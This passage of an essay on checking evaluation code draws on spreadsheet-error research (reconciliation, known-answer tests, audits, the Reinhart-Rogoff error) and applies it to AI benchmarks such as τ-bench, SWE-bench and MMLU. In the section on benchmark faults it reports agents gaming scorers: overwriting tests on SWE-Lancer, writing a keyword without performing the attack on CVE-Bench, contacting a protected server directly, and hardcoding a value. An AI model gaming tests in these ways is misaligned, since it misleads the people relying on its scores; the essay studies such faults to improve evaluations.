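| Someone types flat 4's rent as 1,500 | 53,400 | 53,400 | 0 |
| All the totals leave out flat 4 | 35,400 | 35,400 | 0 |

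The check catches the first mistake. The difference of 12,600 equals flat 4's rent for the year, so the landlord knows where to look. The check misses the typing error because both sums use the same wrong rent. It also misses the last mistake, which is quite likely in practice because someone who writes a total that stops a row short will probably copy it across the table.

In *Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets*, O'Beirne (2009) recommends displaying a large red warning when the totals differ by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.01. The tolerance allows for the tiny rounding differences in Excel's arithmetic. The front sheet should repeat the warning so that nobody prints the report without seeing it.

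To catch an error that both totals share, the landlord needs to compare them with a record from outside the spreadsheet, such as her bank statements. Accountants call this reconciliation. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, give the example of a cinema where one person sells tickets and another collects them, and the manager compares the two counts each evening.

The outside record has to be truly independent. At Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, staff were supposed to gather the data for each trader's value-at-risk themselves. The currency trader John Rusnak persuaded them to use figures from his computer, and he had manipulated those figures. He also talked them out of confirming some trades that were fictitious. His losses had reached $691.2 million by the time a supervisor noticed the missing confirmations.

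### How well the checks work

A typical Operis spreadsheet has about 2,500 unique formulas, of which 400 exist only to check the others. Besides checking the balance, they test for errors such as negative debt, which would mean that the forecast repays a loan twice. If any check fails, a red stripe appears across every sheet.

Colver counted the checks in 11 project finance spreadsheets. Those from Operis and smaller accounting firms had one checking formula for every 3 to 14 calculating formulas, while those from banks and the largest accounting firms had only one for every 200 to 250. The count leaves out tests that flagged unwelcome results, such as a loan repaid late, which may be correct. Most of the tests in the banks' spreadsheets were of this kind. An alert that appears whenever an AI system scores lower than its predecessor similarly flags only unwelcome results.

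Among ordinary spreadsheets, checks are rarer still. Felienne Hermans reports in *New Paper* that 8.8% of the spreadsheets in a well-known research collection contained formulas that test other formulas, and that these tests covered about 35% of the other formulas. In the Tuck School of Business' *Results of SERP On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage* (2015), 24% of respondents said they always test spreadsheets and 17% said they never do. The most popular method was common sense, which 67% used. Panko and Ordway call looking over results for reasonableness a "whiskey cure", meaning a popular remedy that doesn't work.

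Some experimental evidence suggests that built-in checks help. Researchers at Oregon State University developed a spreadsheet in which users can give a cell a permitted range, such as 0 to 100 for a test mark. The software calculates the resulting ranges for cells that depend on it, and circles any value or range that conflicts with them. Burnett, Cook and Pendse tested it with 59 people. *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) reports that people who had the ranges found significantly more bugs, and found them faster, than those who did not.

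However, Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* explains that the researchers had entered the ranges beforehand, so this experiment shows that well-chosen checks help, but not whether people choose them well. In a follow-up study, users entered ranges themselves, mostly accurately. Neither experiment tested cross-total or balance-sheet checks, and Colver's survey counted checks without measuring how many errors they caught. The case for those checks therefore rests mainly on practitioners' experience and on how little effort they take.

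Colver's main worry is that checks create false security. When a hundred checks pass, people assume the spreadsheet is right, and after a change they are tempted to stop work as soon as the warnings disappear. When someone finds a fault that no check caught, Colver's rule, which also suits an evaluation harness, is to add a check for the fault before repairing it. The developer then sees the new check fail on a known error and so knows that it works.

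### What has to add up in an evaluation

Few quantities in an evaluation have to balance, so a score of 62% can be wrong without conflicting with any other number in the results. But the counts of runs that passed, failed or ended in an error must add up to the number attempted.

Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* (2026), a set of 82 difficult tasks drawn from many benchmarks, illustrates a consistency check and its limits. An AI judge reviewed 1,414 runs by nine AI systems and found 134 real solutions, 1,232 real failures, 9 false passes and 39 failures caused by faults in the scorer or the infrastructure. The four counts add up to 1,414, as do the run counts for the nine systems.

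But both sums start from the recorded runs. Nine systems attempting 82 tasks once with each of two scaffolds would make 1,476 runs, 62 more than the judge reviewed. There may be a good reason for this difference, but adding up recorded runs could not have revealed the difference. The number of runs attempted has to come from the evaluation plan.

Terminal-Bench concludes that about 97% of the scorer's verdicts were right. That figure makes the scorer look more reliable than it is, because most runs failed and failures are easy to score. If all 39 faulty failure verdicts were given to correct solutions, the evaluation rejected 23% of correct solutions (39 of 173).

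Another check is to rerun the scorer on the stored outputs and compare the result with the published score. If the scorer is ordinary code, a difference would show that someone had changed it, used the wrong file or copied a number incorrectly. A match doesn't show that the scorer is right, because a faulty scorer would produce the same wrong score both times.

### Testing the scorer on outputs written by hand

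A stronger test than a consistency check is to give the scorer an output whose correct verdict is already known. Panko and Ordway think such tests are hard to do well in finance, because a spreadsheet often calculates something nobody has calculated before. They also note that people tend to choose test cases that will confirm the program is right, when they should choose cases likely to make it fail.

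Evaluation code has an advantage here, because a benchmark comes with reference answers. A checker can write a few outputs by hand and score them without running an AI system at all. For the French maths question whose answer is 2000, these six would be a reasonable start:

| Final line of the output | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Réponse: 2000 | Pass | The scorer cannot read the standard format |
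| Réponse: 2.000 | Pass | It misreads French thousands |
| Réponse: 2000. | Pass | Punctuation changes the verdict |
| Réponse: 2001 | Fail | Its tolerance is too wide |
| Réponse: 1000 ou 2000 | Fail | It accepts a list of guesses |
| (nothing) | Fail | It accepts a missing answer |

Someone who wanted to confirm that the scorer worked might test only the first answer. The Kaggle code keeps only the last number, so it would have marked the second answer wrong, although it is correct, and marked the fifth right.

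The second verdict holds only if the prompt did not forbid separators. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, treat an answer that breaks a stated format as a true failure, but they also found scorers that depend on an unstated format.

A developer can easily generate harmless format changes automatically, as Xin did to produce thousands of rewritten reference answers. The developer can then store these cases with their correct verdicts and rerun them whenever the scorer changes. For spreadsheets, Panko and Ordway consider rerunning tests after changes the most effective use of known-answer tests.

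### An agent that does nothing

When the AI system under test is an agent, its output may be a repaired program or an altered database. Developers can then check the evaluation code with two submissions whose results are known in advance, since the reference solution should pass and an empty submission should fail.

Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write tasks for the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, requires both checks. Harbor, software for running such benchmarks, includes an "Oracle agent" that runs the supplied reference solution unchanged. Task writers may leave out the solution, but then nobody can run that check.

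Zhu and colleagues showed why it matters to test a scorer with an empty submission. On τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service representative, looking up rules and changing records. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the scorer passes it if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

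The scorer may still have graded capable agents correctly, since an agent that looks up the rule and refuses the request also leaves the database unchanged. But the scorer can't distinguish a correct refusal from inactivity, and anyone who reads 35% as a measure of skill needs to know that an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

This result comes from a larger project, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. To develop it, Zhu and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, along with earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist has three parts:

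- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the scorer passes an output if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.
- Reporting: the developers publish the data and code, describe known weaknesses and include statistical uncertainty and simple baselines, such as an agent that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. They ran experiments to measure the effect of some of the faults:

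| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Inactivity passes the impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Random test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |
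| WebArena | Loose text matching and an AI judge that nobody had validated | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |

These figures measure different things. The 38% and the 100% are what an agent with no relevant ability could score, not how far any published score was off. A published score of 35%, for example, can't be 38 points too high. The KernelBench figure is closer to a real correction, because it comes from re-examining programs that an earlier project had reported. On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks were broken, which is also 28%, so the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

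Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist on CVE-Bench, their own benchmark of attacks on websites. One attack uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause. The scorer looked for that word in the database's log, and passed agents that had written it without making anything pause. This raised the measured success rate by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents also passed another type of attack suspiciously often, which led the team to discover that agents could contact a supposedly protected server directly. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

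### Fifteen failures and thirty free passes

Suppose a checker runs the reference solution and an empty submission on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The reference solution fails 15 tasks, and the empty submission passes 30. If no task is in both groups, the other 455 behave as expected.

Each of the 15 tasks has a fault, perhaps in the test, the reference solution or the environment, and the checker has to find out where. An AI system might still pass some of them with a different solution. For the other 30, a pass is not evidence of ability, because the task already passed before anyone worked on it.

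How much the faults matter depends on the AI system. Here are three that pass all 30 of the free tasks and fail all 15 of the broken ones:

| | Passes out of 500 | Reported score | Passes out of the other 455 | Score on those 455 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 60 | 12.0% | 30 | 6.6% |
| Middling system | 300 | 60.0% | 270 | 59.3% |
| Strong system | 470 | 94.0% | 440 | 96.7% |

Half of the weak system's passes were unearned, so its real score is little more than half the reported one. The middling system's score hardly changes because the two faults nearly cancel out. The broken tasks account for half of the strong system's 30 failures.

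The 455 tasks may have faults too. A reference solution cannot expose a test that rejects other correct answers, because it is only one correct answer and usually comes from the same person or code change as the tests. The SWE-bench task pylint-4551, whose tests import a function the description never mentions, would give the expected result in both checks, because the reference solution contains the function and an empty submission doesn't.

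The empty submission is a similarly limited check, because its failure shows only that the tests require something. Terminal-Bench found a task in another benchmark, CRUST-Bench, that agents could pass by hardcoding a value, because the test never checked whether the program had done the calculation. A checker could catch this by adding a third submission that is plausible but wrong, such as the reference solution with one essential step removed.

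Experience with Terminal-Bench suggests that many defects can get past the two checks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that an audit of version 2.0 found defects in 28 of 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, although their ranking hardly changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes one task in which the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query but the tests checked for output from a different system, Spark SQL. A reference solution written to satisfy the tests would pass, while an agent that followed the instructions could fail.

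A reference solution that passes once may fail later. In nine of the tasks, outside software or data had changed since the developers built the benchmark. Another eight had too little computing power or time for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. It makes sense to run each reference solution several times, and again before each major evaluation.

Finding tests that reject correct answers requires a correct answer other than the reference solution. A programmer can write one from the task description without seeing the reference solution or the tests. It takes less work to look for one among the failed outputs of strong AI systems, especially on tasks that none of them passes. When Terminal-Bench's reviewers examined the hardest candidate tasks for Harbor-Index, they rejected about a third as broken. Some of the rejected tasks from SWE-bench Pro had tests that required labels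 and log messages the instructions never specified.

### Recovering a number from simulated data

The statistical code at the end of an evaluation has no reference solution, because nobody knows an AI system's true success rate or time horizon. A checker can instead test the code on an invented AI system whose true values are known.

For METR's time-horizon calculation, the checker might choose a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.8. The formula gives the chance of success on each task, and a random number generator turns those chances into passes and fails. Fitting the curve to these invented results should return roughly four hours and 0.8. The estimates from a single set of results will be off by chance, so the checker repeats the process a few hundred times and averages the estimates.

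METR's accidental penalty on steep curves would have made the average slope too low. A test should use about as much invented data as there is real data. If the program adds up the evidence from every result, a fixed penalty matters less as results accumulate, so a test with a million results might have missed the error.

The same method can check a confidence interval. If a simulated AI system has a true success rate of 80%, about 950 out of 1,000 intervals at the 95% level should contain 80%. The method would also have exposed the error in JPMorgan's spreadsheets, which would have returned about 1% instead of 2% when given market rates simulated with a daily volatility of 2%.

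The invented results follow the formula by design, so this test can show whether the code implements the formula correctly, but not whether real AI systems succeed and fail in the pattern the formula assumes.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Banks can also check a value-at-risk calculation against later events by comparing the forecast with the result of each trading day, which is called back-testing. At 99% confidence, losses should exceed the forecast on two or three days in a trading year of 250. If daily changes follow a normal distribution and an error halves the forecast, losses will exceed it on about 12% of days, or 30 days a year. The bank would notice this within weeks without inspecting any formulas, but it would have taken too much risk in the meantime.

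Most financial models don't get such frequent feedback. Panko and Ordway point out that a small percentage error in a budget can escape notice and still be expensive. They cite a capital budgeting spreadsheet in which a fairly small percentage error would have amounted to several hundred million dollars. If a company buys another based on a faulty forecast and the purchase goes badly, people can easily blame unforeseen events.

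A benchmark score seldom has a later result to compare it with. The nearest counterpart is METR's *Research Update* from 2025, which compared automatic scoring with human review. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 AI system. The scorer ran tests, hidden from the agent, that the projects' developers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time on average, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

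METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand to decide whether the project could accept them as they were. It could not have accepted any of them. Four of the 15 had passed the tests:

| Problem found in review | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
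| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that each passing submission would need about 26 more minutes of work, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a human to do the whole task. These are rough guesses, and the reviewers had not written the original solutions. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so other projects might have accepted the same code.

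METR concludes that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful agents are in practice. Only the first row of the table is relevant to implementation errors, because the tests were not designed to check documentation or formatting. In that row, all 11 failures were correct results, and one of the four passes was false. This is very weak evidence about the true rate of false passes, which could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

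A company that uses agents on its own software could record whether its engineers later accept, rewrite or undo each change that passed the tests, which would give it data closer to a bank's daily results. It would also have to record their reasons, because a change rewritten for style, unlike one undone for giving wrong results, isn't evidence of a fault in the scorer.

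## Independent review, rebuilding and specialised tools

METR's reviewers found a false pass by reading code that had passed the tests. Financial firms also pay people to read other people's formulas, and researchers have measured how many errors these readers find.

### One reader or three

In most of these experiments, a researcher plants errors in a spreadsheet and counts how many each participant finds. Panko reports that participants found an average of 60% of the errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Some errors are much harder to spot than others. In one study of experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than a tenth of participants found each of the three hardest errors, and nobody found all 14 errors.

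In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. People who looked at more cells corrected more errors.

Experience did not help with every error. One formula was meant to give a warning above 70,000 but used 7,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students, perhaps because the professionals understood the logic at a glance and didn't read the number. Another formula pointed to the wrong cell on a different sheet. Of the professionals, 38% corrected it and 46% noticed the error but repaired it wrongly, so a reviewer's corrections also need checking.

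Groups do better than individuals. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, describes an experiment in which students searched a spreadsheet alone and then met in threes. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, and groups found 83%. But if people missed errors independently, three of them would do better still. Each misses 37%, so all three would miss 0.37³, or 5%, and the group would find 95%. The same calculation for two other studies also gives more than the groups achieved:

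| What people inspected | One person | Three people, if independent | Three people, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet (Panko) | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Spreadsheet (Bishop and McDaid's students) | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Program code (Johnson and Tjahjono, cited by Panko) | 23% | 54% | 44% |

Bishop and McDaid combined the results of every possible trio of students instead of having them work in groups, so their 81% assumes that group members would have shared everything they found. The shortfall in all three rows suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. If only one reader in ten notices a particular error, three readers together have a 27% chance of finding it.

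Software companies often review code using a method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. The team first meets to go through the code line by line, so that everyone understands what each part should do. Members then search for errors alone, for about an hour at most and at no more than about 100 lines an hour, because people miss more errors when they work longer or faster. Finally, the team combines its findings into a list of errors but leaves the repairs for later.

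According to Panko, inspections of this kind find 60% to 80% of the errors in a piece of code, while a single reader finds 20% to 40%. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of having more readers. Chaning-Pearce (2021), in *Intro to Financial Modelling*, suggests that a method raises an individual's detection rate from 20–40% to 63%, but the 20–40% is for software and the 63% is for students reading a small spreadsheet. Panko also cites an experiment on spreadsheets that supports the value of one part of the method, the opening meeting, especially when the logic was complex.

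### What developers believe about their own work

Reviews are rare partly because developers think they don't need them. The students in Panko's income-statement experiment also estimated the chance that their own spreadsheet contained an error. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) reports that those working alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made at least one error. Groups of three estimated 13%, but 27% of the groups had made an error. When Panko later showed the results to one class and asked who had built a correct spreadsheet, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

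Experienced people can be just as confident. In an earlier experiment by Brown and Gould, nine experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. Every developer made at least one error, and 63% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors. On average, the developers described themselves as "quite confident" in their work.

Panko's explanation is that developers feel careful because they catch some errors as they work, but they rarely learn about the ones they missed. He compares blackjack dealers with expert bridge players. Both have long experience with cards, but only the bridge players analyse the result of every hand and judge their chances accurately.

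In a second experiment, Panko told some participants how many people had previously got the task wrong. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), a review of such research, reports that these participants were slightly more accurate and less overconfident. A warning takes little effort, but it is no substitute for a review. A harness developer who says that the scorer is fine may be sincere, but a checker should ask who else has read it and what they found.

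### A professional audit

Banks that lend to large projects often require an independent audit of the financial model. Croll (2007), in *A Typical Model Audit Approach*, describes how firms in the City of London do this, typically for spreadsheets with 1,000 to 10,000 unique formulas:

1. The reviewers learn how the spreadsheet is organised and divide it among themselves.
2. They inspect it cell by cell, often with the help of software, and send errors back to the developer.
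3. They check the larger questions, such as whether the balance sheet balances and whether the loan in the spreadsheet matches the loan agreement.
4. They change important assumptions, such as interest rates and costs, and examine the results.
5. They write a report that lists unresolved problems and identifies the exact file by name, date, time and size.

If a change is needed in the third step, the reviewers inspect the affected formulas again. The firm also accepts financial liability for serious errors it misses, which gives it a strong reason to look for them.

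Croll puts the time for a review at 25 hours to many hundreds, and Chaning-Pearce considers more than 150 hours fairly standard. Aurigemma and Panko's *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* mentions an average of about 50 hours for each member of a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours in all.

Colver (2011), in *Drivers of the Cost of Spreadsheet Audit*, analysed 75 audits by his firm, Operis, and found almost no relationship between the hours an audit took and the size of the spreadsheet, measured by its number of unique formulas. The number of versions the client sent mattered more, though it explained only 27% of the variation in hours. Clients sent an average of 8.1 versions, because they were correcting errors and renegotiating the deal at the same time. Each extra version added about 6.5% of the average audit's hours.

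Part of the reason is that Operis's auditors recalculate the revenue, costs, taxes and debt independently and compare the results with the client's, instead of reading every formula. Inserting one row near the top of a sheet can alter every formula below it, so someone who has just read them all may have to reread them, but a second calculation still works. Colver also says that reading formulas is so boring that firms struggle to keep experienced people doing it. Operis sells audits of the kind he recommends, and he gives no figures on how many errors each approach finds.

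The two approaches suit different parts of evaluation code. At 100 lines an hour, three people would need about 37 hours each, or 111 in total, to read a 3,700-line harness, not counting meetings. A forty-line scorer would take each of them less than half an hour. For a long statistical calculation at the end, such as METR's, it may be easier to write a second version and compare the results.

### Recalculating a study of government debt

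The best-known economic spreadsheet to be rebuilt is the one behind *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They compared economic growth in 20 rich countries at different levels of government debt. They reported average growth of −0.1% for years when debt was above 90% of annual output, far below the figure for lower debt. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the result.

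Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results and couldn't. They sent him their spreadsheet. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin identified three main causes of the difference between their results and the original ones.

- **A formula that stopped short.** The average left out the last five rows, which held Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This is the landlord's error on a larger scale.
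- **Missing years.** The calculation excluded several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt. New Zealand was left with one high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%.
- **Weighting.** Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's high-debt years first and then averaged the countries. New Zealand's single year therefore counted as much as Britain's 19.

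Applying the corrections one after another gives these averages for high-debt years:

| Calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| With the five countries restored | 0.3% |
| With the missing years restored as well | 1.9% |
| With every year weighted equally as well | 2.2% |

The formula error accounts for about 0.3 percentage points (the table shows 0.4 because of rounding). Restoring Belgium is the only correction to the formula that affects this category, because Austria and Denmark had no high-debt years and those of Australia and Canada were among the missing years.

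The size of each effect depends on the order in which the faults are corrected. Each of the three faults alone would have lowered the average from 2.2% to about 1.9%. Together they lowered it by 2.3 points because they magnified one another. With so few countries left, New Zealand's bad year had a seventh of the weight in the average.

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong. They denied choosing data to suit their argument and said that the missing years had not been ready when they wrote the paper. They also defended their weighting, which prevents a country with decades of high debt from dominating the average. They pointed out that the original paper's medians, and their later work with more data, still showed growth about one percentage point lower at high debt.

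Barowy, Berger and Zorn (2018) overstate the effect of correcting the errors when they write in *ExceLint* that it reversed the study's conclusions. In the corrected figures, growth still falls from 4.2% in the lowest debt category to 2.2% in the highest, but the sudden drop above 90% disappears.

Only the omitted rows are clearly an implementation error. Reasonable economists can disagree about the weighting, and whether the missing years were an oversight or a choice depends on what data the authors had at the time. Someone rebuilding an evaluation should likewise separate errors from choices by first copying the original's choices about data and averaging. If the scores still differ, the code is wrong or the description is incomplete. After that, they can change the choices one at a time. Developers should also release their working files, because Herndon could see that the published result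 didn't follow from the data but needed the spreadsheet to find out why.

### Three versions of MMLU

A similar episode occurred in AI evaluation in 2023, when Meta's AI system LLaMA-65B scored about 49% on the MMLU benchmark on Hugging Face's leaderboard, although Meta had published a score of about 63%. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) compared three implementations of MMLU: the original code from its creators, Stanford University's HELM harness, and LM Eval, which the leaderboard used. MMLU's questions have four options, labelled A to D, and each implementation used a different method to determine which option the AI system had chosen.

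| Implementation | What it takes as the answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The letter, out of the four, that the AI system considers most probable | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The most probable next token, even if it isn't one of the four letters | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| LM Eval | The most probable of the four complete answers, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% |

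The prompts differed slightly too. The results were all labelled MMLU, but LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by about seven or eight points with the first two implementations and trailed it by four with LM Eval.

Each of the three rules is plausible. For example, an AI system that knows the right answer might be expected to give the full text of that answer a high probability. The mistake was to treat scores from different rules as comparable, and LM Eval's maintainers later changed their version to follow the original. Unlike Herndon, Hugging Face didn't have to write an implementation, because several already existed to compare. An evaluator can do the same on a small scale by running 100 questions through two harnesses and reading the ones they mark differently.

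### OpenAI's two audits

A rebuild checks the harness but usually reuses the benchmark's own tests. OpenAI audited the tests of two coding benchmarks in 2026, and both audits took far more labour than comparing harnesses does.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks selected for review | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
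| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task |
| Tasks judged faulty | At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 200 by the agents and researcher, 249 by the engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | About 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 35.5% of the 138 tasks had tests that required one particular implementation, and another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned. For example, the task sympy-18199 comes from a code change that fixed three problems with one function, but the description covers only one of them and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

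When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, it had three experts examine each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound. The second review had more people, and o3's failures also gave them a much better idea of where to look.

If nobody could fairly solve the 82 faulty tasks, a perfect system would score about 84%. The best published score had by then reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called edit_only that was not required by the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, so the answer was apparently in its training data. The same faulty test can therefore understate one AI system's ability and overstate another's.

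For SWE-Bench Pro, the automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and past attempts. Agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Engineers also reviewed tasks, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. In 74% of cases, their judgements overlapped with the categories from the agents' review. The engineers reported tests that let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

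An AI system can pass a task that the engineers judged broken, so nobody can correct a published score just by adding 30 points to it. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 passes. Removing the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected leaves only 482, so at least 105 of those passes were on rejected tasks. Weak tests can explain about 69 of them. The other 36 or more must come from tasks with a different main fault, where the AI system perhaps guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the solution.

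#### Why failed tasks give half the picture

Reviewing only the tasks that an AI system fails is an efficient way to find false fails, because every false fail is among them, but it is as one-sided as the first repair of CORE-Bench. Suppose the system passes 362 of 500 tasks and fails 138. A perfect review of the 138 failures would find every correct answer that the scorer rejected but would miss any wrong answers among the 362 passes.

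Reviewing a small random sample of passes would close much of the gap. If 20 of 362 passes are wrong, a random sample of 50 has roughly a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro was better in this respect because it also looked for weak tests. But the other 445 tasks received no detailed review, so the number of faults it missed is unknown.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because these benchmarks score its AI systems and a finding that many failures are the benchmark's fault makes those systems look better. That is a reason to check its work, but not to dismiss it. Some of its conclusions went against its interest, including the evidence that GPT-5.2 had seen solutions and the withdrawal of its own recommendation. It also published examples detailed enough for anyone to compare the description with the tests. An auditor with no AI system in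 the ranking could add what is missing by reviewing a random sample of all tasks, both passed and failed.

### Software that looks for suspicious formulas

Audits on this scale are expensive, so people have long hoped that software could do part of the work. In an encouraging early test, Nixon and O'Hara put 17 errors into a company's spreadsheet and tried several auditing programs on it. The best program, developed by the British customs authority, revealed 84% of the errors, and two others revealed 80% and 65%. However, *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010) concludes that such programs do poorly when something is missing from the spreadsheet.

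Aurigemma and Panko studied 44 spreadsheets in which students had naturally made 97 errors. Human readers found 54 of these, or 56%. Five other students, who already knew where the errors were, then ran Excel's error checker and a commercial program on the same spreadsheets and recorded whether the software usefully flagged each one. It did so in 5 of 970 opportunities, about 0.5%.

Most of the errors were planning mistakes, such as a misunderstood instruction, and left nothing odd in the spreadsheet for software to detect. The experiment also left out the programs' maps, which display the pattern of formulas on a sheet. When Powell and colleagues audited 50 real spreadsheets, maps revealed 43% of the errors they found and automatic tests another 35%. These percentages exclude the errors that everyone missed, which may have been harder for software to detect.

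ExceLint, a free add-in for Excel, automates the search for broken patterns. It describes each formula by the position of its inputs relative to the formula itself. The formula =SUM(C5:C9) in cell C10 and =SUM(D5:D9) in D10 both add the five cells above them, so they have the same pattern. ExceLint divides the sheet into rectangles of matching formulas and looks for small changes that would make the layout simpler. It measures simplicity with normalised entropy:

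η = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

n is the number of cells and pᵢ is the share of them in rectangle i. If three of four neighbouring totals match and the fourth doesn't, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and η is 0.41. If the fourth matched too, η would be zero, so ExceLint flags the fourth total as a possible error.

Barowy and colleagues tested ExceLint on 70 spreadsheets. They report a mean precision (the share of flags that are real errors) of 64.1% and a mean recall (the share of real errors that are flagged) of 62.1% per spreadsheet. But they counted precision as 100% whenever the tool flagged nothing, which happened in 33 of the 70. Over the whole collection, it produced 89 correct flags and 223 false ones, so about 29% of its flags were real errors. For CUSTODES, an older tool, the figure was about 3%. ExceLint's recall is probably lower than reported, because the researchers used its own display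 to compile the list of errors.

ExceLint also found Reinhart and Rogoff's omission, but it marked the correct formulas as wrong. The row of totals contained 4 formulas that covered all 20 countries and 16 that stopped short, and the tool treats the smaller group as the error. A person who looked at both groups would still have seen the problem at once. If all 20 formulas had stopped short, they would have matched and the tool would have flagged nothing.

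A harness with scorers for many benchmarks could use the same idea. If forty scorers remove a final full stop before comparing answers and one doesn't, that one is worth checking.

Modelling standards are meant to make such irregularities less common, through rules such as keeping inputs apart from calculations and not typing numbers into formulas. The standards differ on whether developers should repeat a calculation's inputs just above it so that a reader can check each formula without searching. Colver's firm rewrote such spreadsheets without the repetition, making them up to three times more compact. Both layouts have a plausible case, and Colver gives no error counts for either. Panko warns that a rule that prevents one type of error can cause others by giving the developer more to do, and he wants evidence from trials before anyone relies on such rules.

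### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

A statistical method from educational testing looks for irregularities in the results instead of the code. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied it to nine benchmarks. They start from the common practice of summarising an AI system by its total score. If the total really captures everything that matters, each system has a single ability θ and each question a difficulty z, and the chance of a correct answer is:

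p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every question, so systems that answer one question correctly should tend to do well on the others. If strong systems fail a question and weak ones pass it, the method flags it for an expert.

The answer to one question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 7 dollars. The scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so a system could fail for using the question's own notation.

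Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of real faults, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had them. Stanford HAI's news article about the work, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), presents that highest figure as the result across all nine benchmarks. The article also says that as many as one benchmark in twenty is invalid, but the paper's 5% refers to questions in GSM8K.

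The method works best with results from 60 to 80 AI systems made by at least ten organisations, because similar systems make similar mistakes. It can flag a sound question as faulty if the question needs an unusual skill. If every system fails a question, there is no pattern to analyse, so the method can miss a test that rejects all correct solutions. A parser that lowers every score in the same way would not make any one question stand out either. Truong and colleagues found that none of the statistical signals they tried detected every known fault.

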